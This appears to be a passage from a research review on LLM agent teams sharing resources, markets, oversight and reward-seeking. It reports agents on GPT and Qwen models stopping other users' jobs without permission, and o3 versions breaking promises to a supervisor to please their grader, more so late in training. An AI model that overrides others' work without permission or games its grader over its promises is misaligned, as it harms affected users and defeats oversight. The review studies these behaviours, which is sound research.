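Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents with different aims. Each agent served one user, and all the users drew on a shared resource, such as a clinic's calendar or an overnight budget of computing tokens. They compared these agents with a single coordinator that served every user.

In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers had work that needed 288 million tokens but only 100 million to share. Their agents knew which jobs mattered most to their own users and could message one another to decide what to drop. On average across the budget scenarios, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent respectively.

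Larger teams did worse partly because most of their members did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models were less passive, and stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, though the users whose jobs were stopped may not have benefited.

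This result is not evidence that markets fail, because no agent owned any part of the budget or could sell its share, and any agent could cancel anyone else's job. In Baum and Durdanovic's terms, property rights were missing. Since agents could not pay each other for tokens, an agent with an unimportant job had nothing to gain by giving its tokens up. The experiment shows that separate agents can waste a common resource, but not how they would have done with prices.

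The coordinator did not always do better than the team. In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, so agents had to move routine patients and rebook them. Teams of Opus 5 agents at first succeeded in 70.5 per cent of cases. Their success rate rose to 95.3 per cent after Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day booking, act on what other callers said and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator succeeded in 84.3 per cent of cases without those instructions. Much of the teams' initial disadvantage came from behaviour that better instructions could change.

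### Training a subagent to want its reward

The models in MarketBench gained nothing by winning an auction, because their profits were only entries in the operator's accounts and nobody had trained them to increase those profits. To recreate high-powered incentives, an overseer would have to make the rewards affect the subagents' behaviour, for example by training each subagent to increase its own profit. That training might lead a subagent to profit at the expense of the system as a whole.

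Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether OpenAI's o3 model had come to pursue reward over the result that the reward stood for. They studied versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, in which an automatic "grader" scores a model's answers and so decides its reward.

A model that acts to please its grader will normally behave like one that acts as its developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each version and trained them on different invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty; in the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its work.

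| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader much more consistently. A similar trend appeared when the choice was between two coding styles, neither of which was better. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers as training went on, while their preferences between users and developers changed little. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

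These versions of o3 came from a single training run without safety training, so a finished product might behave differently. But the result suggests that the risk in training subagents on their profits is real.

It also suggests how the commitment problem could return. The late version acted on its beliefs about what the grader would reward, much as a division's manager acts on his beliefs about what the owner will do with the accounts. A subagent trained on its profits might stop pursuing them if it believed the overseer would take them back. Højmark and colleagues did not test this, since their graders never reneged on a promised reward.

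### Overseers with more and less power

Most of these experiments assume that the overseer will keep to the rules, which is the part of the puzzle that troubled Williamson. The Hayek machine's code paid every seller automatically, and the operator in MarketBench applied the same formula to every bid. Neither experiment let an overseer confiscate a profit or cancel a contract because a better use for the resources had turned up. The experimenters could have changed the rules, but the agents had no reason to expect it. The results therefore cannot show whether an overseer could make a credible commitment not to intervene.

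A few experiments vary what an overseer can do. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader to some of the agent teams that shared a computing budget. In one version, only the leader could start, stop or resize jobs. In the other, the agents kept those controls and the leader gave advice. Teams with either kind of leader did better than teams without one, whatever their size. However, the advice was not quite optional, because the users told their agents that the leader had the final say.

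Some leaders were also told to rank jobs strictly by value and not to favour agents for being prompt or cooperative, a guard against influence activities. Teams of four and eight whose leaders had this instruction did better than the single coordinator, which had been told only to do its best for everyone.

A leader could also make things worse. In another set of scenarios, four agents had to get software repairs tested and approved before a deadline, without enough time to test every repair. In the hardest scenario, adding a leader without guidance reduced the Opus 5 team's score from 65 per cent of the best possible value to 38 per cent. With no leader, the score rose to 97 per cent once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, although that figure comes from only a handful of runs. In this case the agents needed to know which repairs mattered most, and appointing a leader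 did not meet that need.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) more carefully isolates one managerial power, the power to reject a worker's output and require a revision. In one version of its team, a manager can do this up to twice per run. In the other, the same agent can only comment. The roles, models, tools and data stay the same, so a difference in quality would be good evidence about that power. But a worker whose draft is rejected loses nothing it was promised, so the design tests supervision more than incentives.

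A worker's effort can depend on which model manages it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes games in which one model manages four workers that share an underlying model. Claude workers always cooperated, but they contributed an average of only 10 tokens each under a Qwen manager, compared with almost 20 under a Claude or Grok manager. These comparisons change which model is the manager, so they cannot show what would happen if the same manager gained the power to take back a reward.

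A direct test of Williamson's argument would need subagents with something to lose. An experimenter could train them on the profits they keep, then truthfully tell half of them that the overseer can revise those profits after the work is done and the other half that it cannot. The experimenter would then compare how hard each group works before any revision. The overseer would also need occasional good reasons to step in, because otherwise it could give up that power and lose nothing. If both groups worked equally hard, fear of a broken promise would not be what limits an internal market of such subagents.
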